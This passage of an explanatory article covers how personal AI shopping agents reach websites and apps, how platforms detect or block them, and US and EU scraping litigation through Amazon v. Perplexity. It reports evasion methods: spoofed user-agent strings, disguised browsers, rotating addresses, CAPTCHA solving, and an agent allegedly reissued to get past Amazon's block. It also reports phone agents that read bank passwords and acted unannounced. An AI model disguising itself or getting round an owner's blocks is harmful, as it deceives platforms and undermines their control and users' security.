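# Will Platforms Lock Out Personal AI Agents? What the Fights over Scraping Predict

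## What a personal agent is and how it reaches a service

A personal AI agent is software that carries out tasks for its user on websites and in apps. It opens pages, fills in forms, sends messages and pays. Unlike a chatbot that suggests what to buy for dinner, an agent places the order. Several companies now offer these agents to the public. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an agent inside it. Meta released an agent called Muse in September 2026. It can order groceries online or call customer service, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). OpenAI announced its own personal agents, called "dots", on September 29 (Bisaha, 2026, *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*).

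Nearly everything people want an agent to do happens on a platform, meaning a website, app or operating system that someone else owns. The owner designed it for human visitors, often earns money from what they look at, and may not want software there in their place. Whether the owner can keep an agent out depends a lot on how the agent reaches the platform.

### Five routes to the same groceries

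Suppose a user wants an agent to reorder last week's groceries from the same supermarket. The agent may run inside the user's own browser, as it does in Perplexity's browser, Comet. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) describes in detail how Comet works. EFF, a digital-rights group, and four allies filed the brief in support of Perplexity after Amazon sued the company over Comet. Comet combines an ordinary browser on the user's computer, an assistant inside that browser, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers. The browser requests the supermarket's page as any browser would. The assistant reads the page and sends the user's instruction and some of the page's content to Perplexity's servers. The servers determine the next step, and the assistant carries it out.

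Only the browser contacts the shop. It uses the user's login, and the password and cookie stay on the user's device. The cookie is a string of characters that the shop issues at login and the browser sends back with each later request, so that the shop recognizes the customer. The shop therefore sees a known customer on a known computer at the usual internet address. If anything reveals the agent, it is probably the way it moves through the site. The brief is advocacy, but it agrees with Amazon that some information from the page goes to Perplexity.

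Muse runs its browser in the cloud instead of on the user's machine. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a separate virtual computer for each user, where Muse keeps working after the user closes the app. Muse still logs in as the user, but Meta stores the login details and, according to Meta, Muse can use a password without seeing it. After getting the user's approval for a purchase, Muse can pay through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, which generates a card number for that one purchase.

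The supermarket recognizes the customer's account, but the request normally comes from a data-center computer the customer has never used, with a card number the supermarket has never seen. An order from a thief with a stolen password would look much the same.

On a phone, people usually order groceries through the supermarket's app, so the agent needs a way to operate another company's app. Android's accessibility service, an interface built for disabled users, lets one app read the screen and operate other apps. After the user grants permission once, the agent can open the supermarket's app, read the order history and tap the button to buy again. The order comes from the user's phone, through the supermarket's own app, with the user already signed in, so the supermarket's servers receive what looks like an ordinary order. The app can check whether an accessibility service is running, but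 a blind customer's screen reader uses the same interface, so this check alone doesn't show that an agent is placing the order.

An agent on this route can see much more than its task requires. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes a Chinese think tank's study of six smartphones with AI agents. The agents could see bank card passwords and chat logs, and could tap and swipe without notifying the user. Some phones turned this access off after a task, but others turned it on to hail a ride and left it on.

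A phone maker can also build the agent into the operating system. ByteDance and ZTE did this with the Doubao phone of December 2025. According to Sacks, its agent had blanket access to the screen and to the content of every app. A grocery order still goes from the user's phone through the shop's app under the user's login, but the taps now come from the operating system, and there may be no separate helper app for the shop's app to detect. Banks could not tell the agent's actions from the customer's, and many of China's biggest apps blocked the phone within days.

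The last route bypasses the screen and uses an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that a platform publishes for other companies' software. The supermarket might offer commands to list past orders, fill a basket and pay, and the AI company's servers would send them. Typically the user approves the connection once and the platform issues a token, a revocable key that permits only certain actions, so the user doesn't have to share a password. The platform can see which company is making a request, for which customer and for what action, and it can refuse. The agent can do only what the platform has provided a command for.

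Users can already link OpenTable and Ticketmaster accounts to Muse, according to Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel*. Many developers connect agents to services through the Model Context Protocol, a common format that Anthropic introduced in 2024, but only some services support it. Sacks notes that Gaode Map, one of China's main mapping apps, supports the protocol while the ticket seller Meituan does not, so an agent planning an evening out could use it to get directions but not tickets.

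One agent may use several of these routes. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that an independent inspection of Muse's code found three separate checkout paths.

### Crawlers, fetchers and agents

The supermarket's website has other automated visitors, and people arguing about "bots" often don't distinguish between them. A crawler gathers pages in bulk for its operator, to build a search index or train an AI model. It might copy every product page in the shop without any customer asking it to. A fetcher reads one or a few pages to answer a question somebody has just asked, such as what oat milk costs there today. Neither normally needs an account, whereas an agent acts inside a user's account, where it can change an address or spend money.

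Crawlers copy a great deal but can't access anyone's order history. An agent buying groceries reads perhaps a dozen pages, all of which its user is entitled to see, but a mistake costs money. Complaints about copyright and volume therefore apply mostly to crawlers, while complaints about stolen accounts and disputed purchases apply mostly to agents.

Crawlers collecting training data still made up most AI-driven traffic in 2025, at 67.5 percent, according to figures from the cybersecurity firm HUMAN Security reported by Fortune (2026). Traffic from agents that click links and fill out forms grew by 7,851 percent over the year, but it started so low that it remained a tiny percentage of the total, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*.

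Operators' own labels blur the categories further. Google lists the agents it hosts as "user-triggered fetchers", alongside the software that makes link previews for text messages. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* found that over 36 percent of crawler activity on the company's network, which carries traffic for many websites, came from crawlers that mix search, agent use and training. A site owner who blocks one of these crawlers to keep the site's text out of training may also block an agent acting for a customer.

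### Labels, requests and contracts

Websites have three old ways of dealing with automated visitors, none of which blocks them. One is the user-agent string, the line of text in which a browser or bot tells a website what software it is. The string for Google's hosted agents looks much like the Chrome browser's, with the words "compatible; Google-Agent" added. The visitor writes this line itself, so it can be false. TechIntelPro reported that DataDome, a company that sells bot detection, had counted 16.4 million requests falsely using the name of one Meta bot and 7.9 million using that of a ChatGPT bot. Google publishes the internet addresses its agents use, so a site can check whether a visitor using the Google-Agent name is real, but this doesn't help the site identify an agent that leaves its name off.

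Robots.txt is a file that lists the pages a site's owner wants bots to avoid. Compliance is voluntary, though operators of crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot say they honor it. According to the website AI Crawler Check, Google's position is that user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file because a person asked for the page. This is somewhat reasonable, since nobody expects Chrome to check robots.txt before opening a link. It also means that the best-known signal a site can send to bots has little effect on personal agents.

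Terms of service are the contract a user accepts when opening an account. They can forbid all automated access, but they don't stop an agent from loading a page. A platform can enforce them afterwards by closing the account or going to court.

The usual advice to an owner who wants to restrict a page is to put it behind a login. That works against crawlers but not against a personal agent, which can log in with its user's password.

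### Blocked, tolerated or channeled

A platform's treatment of outside agents can end in one of three ways. A service is *blocked* when its owner forbids outside agents and stops most of them in practice, so a ban in the terms of service doesn't count if agents still use the service freely. For example, in September 2026 Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from its Muse assistant and then shut Muse out, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon said that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use" (quoted in Herrera 2026, *Meta’s Muse AI is exploding in popularity*).

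A service is *tolerated* ground when agents use it without permission and the platform does not or cannot stop most of them. An example is an online shop that has no arrangement with Meta, but where Muse browses, fills the cart and pays through the ordinary pages. The owner may be happy with the sale or may not have noticed the agent.

A service is *channeled* when it admits agents only through a route with conditions, such as identification, certification, a contract or a fee. Stores that sell through ChatGPT's checkout are an example. ChatGPT's shopping feature buys through OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol, under which the store gives the agent access to its checkout, according to *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a set of figures from Forter, which screens online orders for fraud. The feature cannot buy from stores that do not support the protocol.

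The same shop may channel ChatGPT and tolerate Muse, so a classification has to name the service, the agent and the date. A platform's own agent doesn't count as admission. Amazon's Buy for Me, for example, doesn't give outside agents any more access.

Forter's figures give a rough idea of how agents' completed purchases divide between stores' own pages and protocols. In the week of November 23, 2026, 80 percent of agents' orders on its network went through stores' own pages and 20 percent through a protocol. The stores' pages had only 15 percent in the week of September 7, just as Muse appeared. Some of those stores may have welcomed the agents, and the figures leave out every attempt that a platform stopped, so the 80 percent is not a measure of the tolerated share of the whole web.

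Platforms give four main reasons for keeping agents out:

- Fraud: an agent rushing through a checkout can look exactly like a criminal's script, and the platform may have to treat both alike.
- Load: agents can open many pages without buying, and HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) put 80 percent of their activity in August on product and search pages against 2.1 percent on checkout and payment.
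- Lost advertising: software is less susceptible to advertisements made for people, as Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) observed, and Herrera calls advertising a key profit driver for Amazon.
- Liability: when an agent orders the wrong thing, somebody has to bear the cost, and it is often unclear whether that is the user, the shop, the bank or the agent's maker.

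Users counter that they may choose their own tools for visiting a site they are entitled to visit. EFF and its allies make this argument when they object to giving companies like Amazon "veto power" over how the public reaches public pages.

### How many people use agents

By late 2026, agents had millions of users but a very small share of commerce. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports, from internal Meta data for the weeks after the launch, that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. Over the same days a year earlier, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds, about two thousand times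 as much.

Forter reported that agents' orders over the same holiday period, counted from November 26, were 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. The two figures are compatible because Forter gives a multiple without the starting number, and agents placed hardly any orders a year earlier. Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54 percent of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23 percent trust it to handle transactions.

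Which agent leads depends on whether one counts visits or purchases. In HUMAN Security's August count of visits, Comet had 40.7 percent of agent traffic and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome had 22 percent. Both work in the user's own browser. ChatGPT Agent, which runs its browser on OpenAI's servers, had 19.8 percent. The firm's customers blocked a record 21.9 percent of agent traffic that month. These figures cover only web traffic, so they offer little evidence about agents that operate phone apps by tapping the screen.

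In Forter's count of orders for November 23 to 29, Muse had 53 percent, xAI's Grok 19 percent and ChatGPT 18 percent. Comet is not on the list. Part of the reason may be that people use Comet to look things up and then make the purchase themselves. Forter may also be unable to identify Comet's purchases, since an order from the customer's own browser, with the customer's cookie, is hard to tell from one the customer placed by hand.

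## What scraping lawsuits settled and left open

A platform that cannot detect an automated visitor, or cannot block it, can still sue the company behind it. Courts had decided almost nothing about personal agents before Amazon sued Perplexity, so lawyers on both sides argue from cases about scraping, which means using software to collect data from pages made for people. Platforms have brought such cases since about 2000, with mixed results. A scraper could win the main legal argument and still have to stop, as happened in the best-known case.

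### The anti-hacking law

American platforms have relied most on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law. It is mainly a criminal statute, but it also lets a victim sue. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, lists what the victim must show. The opinion comes from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California. The defendant must have:

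1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. without authorization, or beyond the authorization it had,
3. and thereby obtained information
4. from a protected computer,
5. with a resulting loss of at least $5,000 within one year.

The third and fourth elements are seldom disputed. Loading a page obtains information, and a "protected computer" is any computer used in interstate commerce, which includes practically every commercial website. For years hardly anyone argued about the word "accessed" either. Most disputes were about who can give authorization and how a platform revokes it. Loss was less often an issue, because the statute counts the reasonable cost of responding to an offense, and a few engineers can spend $5,000 worth of time on a problem in a week.

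Because the same words define a crime, courts try not to read them too broadly. Under the rule of lenity, a judge who finds a criminal statute truly ambiguous must choose the reading that favors the defendant, even in a civil case between two companies. This has helped scrapers a lot. A broad reading of "without authorization" would cover scraping, but it might also make it a crime for an employee to check sports scores on an office computer.

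### Who can give permission, and who can take it away

Craigslist sued 3Taps in 2012 for copying its classified ads and passing them on to other sites, including one that put apartment listings on a map. Anybody could read the ads without an account. Craigslist had sent 3Taps a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its internet addresses, but 3Taps came back through different ones. 3Taps argued that nobody needs authorization to read a public page. Judge Charles Breyer disagreed in 2013, ruling that Craigslist had given everyone permission and could withdraw it from one visitor. The ruling only let the case go forward, but 3Taps settled in 2015 for $1 million and shut down.

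Facebook's suit against Power Ventures has more in common with today's disputes, because Power acted for users inside their own accounts. Power.com let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. In December 2008 it offered $100 to the first hundred people who brought a hundred friends to the site. When a user clicked "Yes, I do!", Power created an event, photo or status on their Facebook profile, and invitations went out to their friends. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and tried to get Power to join Facebook Connect, its program for outside developers, which had its own terms. Power refused, and when Facebook blocked its internet address, it switched to another.

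The court accepted that users' consent gave Power at least arguable permission until the letter arrived, but not afterward. It said that clicking the button was "akin to allowing a friend to use a computer", in a passage quoted by Courthouse News. The Ninth Circuit's *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), named for Power's chief executive, held that once a platform has explicitly revoked permission, neither technical tricks nor a third party's help will excuse further access. It also held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA.

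The judges explained the first rule with an analogy to a bank. If a customer lends a friend the key to a safe deposit box and the friend arrives carrying a shotgun, the bank may throw the friend out, whatever the customer wants, because it owns the building where the box is kept. Similarly, a user's permission to use their password may not be enough to let someone else onto a platform. But the analogy relies heavily on the friend being an obvious threat. Power was sending promotional invitations through Facebook, more than 60,000 of them by email alone, and an agent that reorders groceries does nothing so obviously unwelcome.

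Power had ended its campaign in January 2009, long before the appeals court ruled, and went out of business in 2011. The Supreme Court refused to hear its appeal in October 2017 (Robertson and Romeo, *U.S. Supreme Court Rejects CFAA Appeal by Power Ventures against Facebook*). On remand, Facebook's award fell from about $3 million to roughly $80,000, but it also won a permanent injunction, and the Ninth Circuit (2019) upheld the outcome. The case showed platforms that they could turn a contract dispute into a hacking claim by sending a cease-and-desist letter and blocking the other company's IP addresses.

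In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court made such claims harder to win. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court held that this didn't violate the CFAA, because liability depends on whether a person may enter a computer, or an area within it, and not on their motive. As ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) explains, lower courts now ask whether the gates are "up or down". The Court left open whether a gate must be a technical barrier or can also be a written policy. This matters a lot for agents, because a platform can write a policy against them far more easily than it can build a barrier that stops them but admits their users.

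The Ninth Circuit applied the gate test to scraping in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. LinkedIn sent a cease-and-desist letter in 2017, and hiQ sued to keep its access. The appeals court sided with hiQ in 2019 and again, after *Van Buren*, in April 2022. It reasoned that a page anyone can view without a password has no gate, so viewing it requires no permission that a letter could revoke. The court distinguished *Power Ventures* because Facebook's pages sat behind a login. The decision left little of the reasoning in *3Taps* standing for public pages.

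The judges also worried that companies with full control over such data might create "information monopolies", a phrase that the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) repeats. The ACLU and a free-speech institute filed the brief in support of Perplexity. It points out that journalists and academics scrape too, for example to study discrimination on rental sites, and quotes a 2018 ruling that compared scraping to using a tape recorder instead of taking notes. The comparison is fair for one researcher, but less so for a company whose software makes millions of requests a day.

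hiQ's victory is still binding law in the Ninth Circuit. It didn't save hiQ. In November 2022 the trial judge, Edward Chen, found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles, and in December the two companies agreed to a judgment with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction, as the law firm Ropes & Gray recounts in a footnote. hiQ had accepted the agreement itself, as a business customer of LinkedIn, and the people it hired to check data had made false accounts. By then it had all but stopped operating.

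Judge Chen had left it to a trial to decide whether LinkedIn had waived its right to object, but the trial never took place. hiQ argued that it had, because LinkedIn employees had attended hiQ's conferences for years before the letter. A platform that tolerates agents for a long time and then changes its mind may face the same argument.

The last of these cases involved the software most like an agent in a browser. BrandTotal, an advertising analytics company, paid Facebook users to install a browser extension that recorded the advertisements they saw. Meta sued. As Smith describes the 2022 ruling, the 2021 version of the extension logged only what Facebook had already sent to the user in normal use and did not itself communicate with Facebook's servers. The trial court declined to count this as access by BrandTotal. The same ruling went against BrandTotal on the contract claim and on its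 use of fake accounts to fetch pages behind the login. BrandTotal settled that autumn, paid Meta an undisclosed sum and accepted a permanent ban on scraping Facebook and Instagram.

*Power Ventures* and *BrandTotal* therefore supported opposite conclusions about software that works inside a real user's account. They differed on who was accessing the platform. The *Power Ventures* court had assumed, with little discussion, that Power itself accessed Facebook. That assumption was the deciding issue in the 2026 Amazon appeal, and *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the ruling an important step in distinguishing the "infamous" *Power Ventures*.

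### Contract, copyright and trespass

A platform that loses under the CFAA, or expects to, can bring other claims. LinkedIn beat hiQ on breach of contract. That claim doesn't require proof that anyone bypassed an access barrier, hacked a system or caused a $5,000 loss, but it does require a contract that covers the conduct.

Meta sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data and the tools for collecting it. Bright Data had held Facebook and Instagram accounts and so had accepted Meta's terms, which ban automated collection. In January 2024 Judge Chen, who had also ruled against hiQ, decided that the terms governed "use" of the services and that reading public pages while logged out did not count as use. Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in, and it dropped the case the next month.

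That gap won't help most personal agents. An agent that checks an order history or pays for groceries has to log in, and its user clicked "I agree" when opening the account. But the contract binds the user, who is also the platform's customer. Suing customers for letting software shop is unattractive, and the damages from one unauthorized grocery order would be close to nothing. The platform could accuse the agent's maker of inducing customers to breach their agreements, but it would have to prove that the maker knew of the terms and caused the breach, and that the breach did the platform real harm. Closing the customer's account would cost the platform much less than either lawsuit.

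X, formerly Twitter, faced another obstacle, preemption, when it sued Bright Data for scraping public posts. Under this doctrine, US copyright law overrides state-law claims that are copyright claims in substance. X has only a license to use its users' posts. In May 2024 Judge William Alsup held that X could not use state law to control the copying and sale of posts whose copyright belonged to other people. Otherwise, each platform could run a private copyright system with no fair use or other limits. He dismissed the suit but left X room to bring new claims about strain on its servers.

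Copyright preemption is a good defense for a company that copies and resells data, but a poor one for the maker of an agent. When an airline objects that software booked a seat, its complaint is about a transaction and doesn't resemble a copyright claim. The agent's maker may therefore be unable to use some of the protection that scrapers have gained in court, because that protection is for copying.

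Trespass to chattels is an old claim for interfering with someone else's property, here a server. eBay used it in 2000 to win an injunction against Bidder's Edge, a site that compared auctions and sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day. Those requests were only about 1.5 percent of eBay's traffic, but the judge reasoned that others would follow if Bidder's Edge were allowed to continue. In 2003 California's highest court tightened the rule in *Intel v. Hamidi*, a case about a former employee's mass emails. The owner now has to show that the system suffered actual harm or was likely to.

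One person's errand cannot meet that test, but the combined load from everybody's errands might, if a platform could attribute enough of it to a single company's agents. Platforms still sue for trespass to chattels. In its complaint against SerpApi and Perplexity, Reddit (2025) mentions that it had already sued Anthropic on that claim, along with breach of contract, unjust enrichment and unfair competition.

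### When a bot check counts as a digital lock

The newest theory comes from section 1201 of the US copyright act, which Congress added in 1998 with pirated DVDs and software in mind. It forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and a separate part forbids offering tools for doing so. The plaintiff need not show a minimum loss, and damages run from $200 to $2,500 for each act, as Google (2025) noted in its complaint against SerpApi. If an agent had a million users and each bypassed one such measure once, its maker would owe at least $200 million.

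A platform's first difficulty is establishing what counts as a lock, and a robots.txt file does not count as one. In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein held that OpenAI had not circumvented anything by crawling sites whose robots.txt files disallowed it, according to Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*. Like a sign on a lawn, the file states a rule but does not block anyone who ignores it.

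Google launched SearchGuard in January 2025 to stop companies from scraping its search results. It sends a visitor's browser a small program, which a normal browser runs without the user noticing, and blocks software that can't respond correctly. SerpApi, a firm of about 42 people that sells Google's search results to other businesses, soon got around it. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) quotes SerpApi's founder describing "creating fake browsers" with many internet addresses. Google says that SerpApi also solved a challenge once with a genuine request and shared the resulting pass with machines around the world.

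Google sued in December 2025 and has lost twice. On July 20, 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California ruled that SearchGuard does not protect a copyrighted work when the results page contains none. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* explains that Google itself had described its results as information from the public web, only some of which comes with copyrighted material. Some pages do show copyrighted material, such as a licensed photograph in the box beside the results, but Google had failed to allege that the copyright owners authorized SearchGuard.

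Google amended its complaint against SerpApi again in August, adding details of its licensing terms (Southern, 2026, *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms*). On November 9 the judge dismissed that version too. She gave Google until November 30 to amend once more, after which the case would end for good. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, stresses that the judge did not declare the scraping lawful.

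Google still won several points that could matter more for agents than the dismissal. The judge accepted that disguised browsers, rotating addresses and software that solves CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from bots) can amount to circumvention. She also held that a company can sue without owning the copyright, and that offering a circumvention service is enough even without a sale.

Reddit has done better in New York in a case over the same technical measure. It claims that SerpApi scraped Reddit posts out of Google's results and that Perplexity, a SerpApi customer, used them to answer questions. At the end of July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer let the core of the case, the claims under section 1201(a), proceed, according to MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026). The defendants had argued that a measure cannot control access to posts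 that any human may read. The judge replied that facial recognition that opens a door "for residents but not for other visitors" is still a lock, as quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). He also found it plausible that Perplexity itself had circumvented the measure, because Reddit alleged that Perplexity ran the queries.

He also thought excerpts several sentences long could be creative enough for copyright protection. But he threw out the claim under section 1201(b), which covers measures that restrict what people do with a work once they have access to it, and he held that copyright law preempted Reddit's claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition.

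The two courts now differ over the license between Reddit and Google. Judge Engelmayer found that Reddit had plausibly authorized SearchGuard through its partnership agreement with Google and the rights Reddit's users grant it. In November Judge Gonzalez Rogers found that Google's account of the Reddit license did not show any such authorization by the owners. The rulings differ partly because Reddit's pleadings described specific restrictions and duties to protect its content. The courts also seem to disagree about how directly an owner has to approve a lock that somebody else runs. Both are trial courts ruling on what the plaintiffs allege, and they sit in different appeals circuits, so neither ruling settles the question for the other court.

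An online shop would have an easier time than Google because it owns many of its product photographs and descriptions and can put its own bot check in front of them. If an agent poses as an ordinary browser to pass the check, both rulings give the shop some support. The agent's maker would answer that the customer is entitled to see the page and has merely sent a helper. In Judge Engelmayer's comparison, the customer is a resident, and neither court had to decide whether a resident's helper may use the door.

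Scraping continues, and SerpApi (2026) announced after the July ruling that it would keep serving its customers. Those customers have few alternatives. Novaknown reports that Google's own search interface for outside software is closed to new customers and will shut down on January 1, 2027. Google has also used technical measures, which have hurt scrapers more than anything a judge has ordered in the case. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 Google stopped letting tools request a hundred results at a time, which raised one large company's costs tenfold, and that when another firm found a workaround, Google blocked it within five days.

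### Ryanair in Europe and America

For most of two decades, the airline Ryanair has fought websites that resell or compare its fares. PR Aviation, a Dutch comparison site, took flight data from Ryanair's website after ticking a box to accept terms that forbade automated extraction for commercial purposes. EU law gives the lawful user of a protected database some rights that no contract can remove, including the right to extract insubstantial parts of it. In January 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that these rights exist only where copyright or the special database right protects the database. If neither does, the owner may restrict users by contract as much as national law allows.

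Oddly, the owner of a database that earns no legal protection can have more control by contract than the owner of one that does. The result could still favor agents in some cases, since the few pages an agent reads during an errand would normally be an insubstantial part of a protected database. But this only helps with reading, and doesn't settle whether the agent may log in and buy a ticket.

In 2020 Ryanair sued Booking.com in Delaware under the CFAA, alleging that a contractor working for Booking had gone behind the login on Ryanair's website to book flights for Booking's customers. In July 2024 a jury found that Booking had induced the contractor to access the site without authorization, with intent to defraud. The jury put Ryanair's loss at $5,000, the minimum the statute requires for such a claim.

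In January 2025 Judge William Bryson set the verdict aside. He found that Ryanair had not proved even that much loss of the kind the statute covers. Ryanair had spent money on systems to block bots and verify customers but had not tied enough of that spending to Booking's access. The Supreme Court had remarked in *Van Buren* that the statute's definition of loss focuses on technological harm, and a paid booking causes little harm of that kind.

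Ryanair had already obtained most of what it wanted by other means. Booking and several other travel sites removed its flights in December 2023, seven months before the verdict. From January 2024 Ryanair signed agreements with travel agencies that accepted its conditions on pricing and customer details. Access to bank data moved from scraping to licensing in a broadly similar way, though regulators played a larger role.

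### How the cases ended

The table leaves out *Van Buren*, which involved no scraping. "Account" means the login that the scraper used, if any.

| Case | Data | Account | Legal theory | Who won | Did the scraping stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist v. 3Taps (2013) | Public | None | CFAA | Craigslist, at an early stage | Yes, after a settlement in 2015 |
| Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016) | Logged-in | Users' own | CFAA | Facebook | Yes, in 2009, before any ruling |
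| hiQ v. LinkedIn (2022) | Public, some logged-in | None, some fake | CFAA, then contract | hiQ on the CFAA, LinkedIn on contract | Yes, and hiQ had nearly ceased business |
| Meta v. BrandTotal (2022) | Logged-in | Users' own, some fake | CFAA and contract | Split; BrandTotal won on its passive extension | Yes, after a settlement |
| Meta v. Bright Data (2024) | Public | None | Contract | Bright Data | No |
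| X v. Bright Data (2024) | Public | None | Contract and trespass | Bright Data, on the first complaint | No |
| Ryanair v. PR Aviation (2015) | Public, after ticking a box | None | Contract and database right | Ryanair, on the point of EU law | The ruling did not decide it |
| Ryanair v. Booking (2024–25) | Logged-in | Used by a contractor | CFAA | Ryanair with the jury, Booking with the judge | Booking dropped the flights before trial |
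| Google v. SerpApi (2026) | Public | None | Section 1201 | SerpApi, twice | No |
| Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity (2026) | Public | None | Section 1201 | Reddit, on its section 1201(a) claims at an early stage | No court has ordered it to |

Whether a scraper went behind a login was the best single predictor of who won. Scrapers of public pages have mostly won since 2019. The main exception is Reddit's case, where the court has so far tested only Reddit's allegations. Scrapers that went behind a login mostly lost, at least in part, though Booking avoided liability because Ryanair could not prove its loss. Fake accounts were especially damaging because they made it easy for a judge to find a breach of contract and made the scraper look dishonest.

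Whether the scraping stopped depended more on money than on the law. 3Taps, Power and hiQ were small companies, and all three had closed or nearly closed by the time their cases ended. Bright Data, which sells data from many sites, could afford to fight. A platform may be able to exhaust a start-up with legal fees, but it can't expect to do that to Meta, Google or OpenAI, which are among the companies behind today's leading agents.

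Much of this law concerns bulk copying and applies poorly to an agent doing a task for a user. The agent doesn't copy a database or sell posts, and it often brings the platform a sale, so the usual evidence of harm is missing. But it nearly always works behind a login, where scrapers did worst in court, and it can't rely on copyright preemption when the platform objects to what it did rather than what it copied.

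The cases about acting in a real customer's account are the better guide, but there are few of them. Power acted with its users' consent, from its own servers, and lost because it continued after Facebook told it to stop. An agent like Muse is in a similar position, since it logs in as the user from a computer in the cloud. BrandTotal's extension ran in the user's own browser, as Comet's assistant does, and BrandTotal won on the CFAA. But its extension only observed what was on the page, while an agent that buys groceries also has to click buttons.

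## Amazon v. Perplexity: who accesses a site when an agent shops

Amazon and Perplexity were arguing about shopping agents before Comet existed. In November 2024, Perplexity's Buy with Pro feature placed Amazon orders for its customers through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a lawyer's letter to Perplexity giving Amazon's side, states that customers could have had trouble returning goods, and that Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies had agreed on terms.

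Before Comet's release, Amazon also told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store. Perplexity released Comet in 2025 anyway, and the browser's assistant shopped inside customers' own accounts. Comet's user-agent string did not show when the assistant was active, and Amazon says it made Comet look like Google Chrome. In early August Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the assistant, as Amazon's Conditions of Use require for agents. Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked the assistant. Kaba claims Perplexity got around the block within 24 hours by releasing a new version of Comet. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after the block, and the appeals court did not settle this.

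Amazon said it was demanding transparency. But if Perplexity had labeled its assistant honestly, Amazon could also have blocked it, as the appeals court noted, so Perplexity had an obvious reason not to.

Amazon sent the letter on October 31, 2025, and sued on November 4 under the CFAA and California's similar law on computer access. It argued that a trespass is just as unlawful when it "involves code rather than a lockpick", as quoted in MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025).

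### An injunction that never took effect

Amazon also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would keep the assistant out of the store while the case continued. To get one, a company must normally show that it will probably win and is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order serves the public interest.

Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal trial court for Northern California, granted the injunction on March 9, 2026, though she thought it was a close call. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she found Amazon had not authorized Perplexity's access, and that the customers' permission made no difference. She also found that Amazon's engineers had spent well over $5,000 worth of time detecting and blocking Comet.

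Kieran McCarthy, writing on Eric Goldman's blog, called her decision "a shockingly poor effort". This is somewhat harsh. The order was short, but its main point, that a user's consent cannot replace the platform's, came from *Power Ventures*, a precedent she had to follow.

Judge Chesney gave Perplexity seven days to ask the appeals court for a pause. The Ninth Circuit granted one just before the injunction was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), so Comet was never forced off Amazon.

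When the appeals court heard the case in June, Judge Eric Tung said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy", according to a news report on Stockopedia. He suggested an analogy in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. Perplexity instead compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at checkout without Apple entering the shop's computers. But Comet's assistant can also choose what to buy, which Safari doesn't do.

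### Why the user did the accessing

On August 4 the panel threw out the injunction, with no dissent. The panel's reasoning depends on how Comet moves data. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon. Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the opinion, took this last point from EFF's brief and the companies' descriptions of the system.

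Amazon argued that the assistant's actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity made the decisions. Perplexity's servers worked out each step, and Perplexity had said that the assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper".

Smith began with the text of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. Smith read "whoever" to mean a person and considered the assistant, "however advanced", a tool. But Amazon had sued Perplexity, not the assistant, and the definition that Smith cited includes companies. Classifying the assistant as a tool therefore doesn't rule out that Perplexity accessed Amazon's computers through it.

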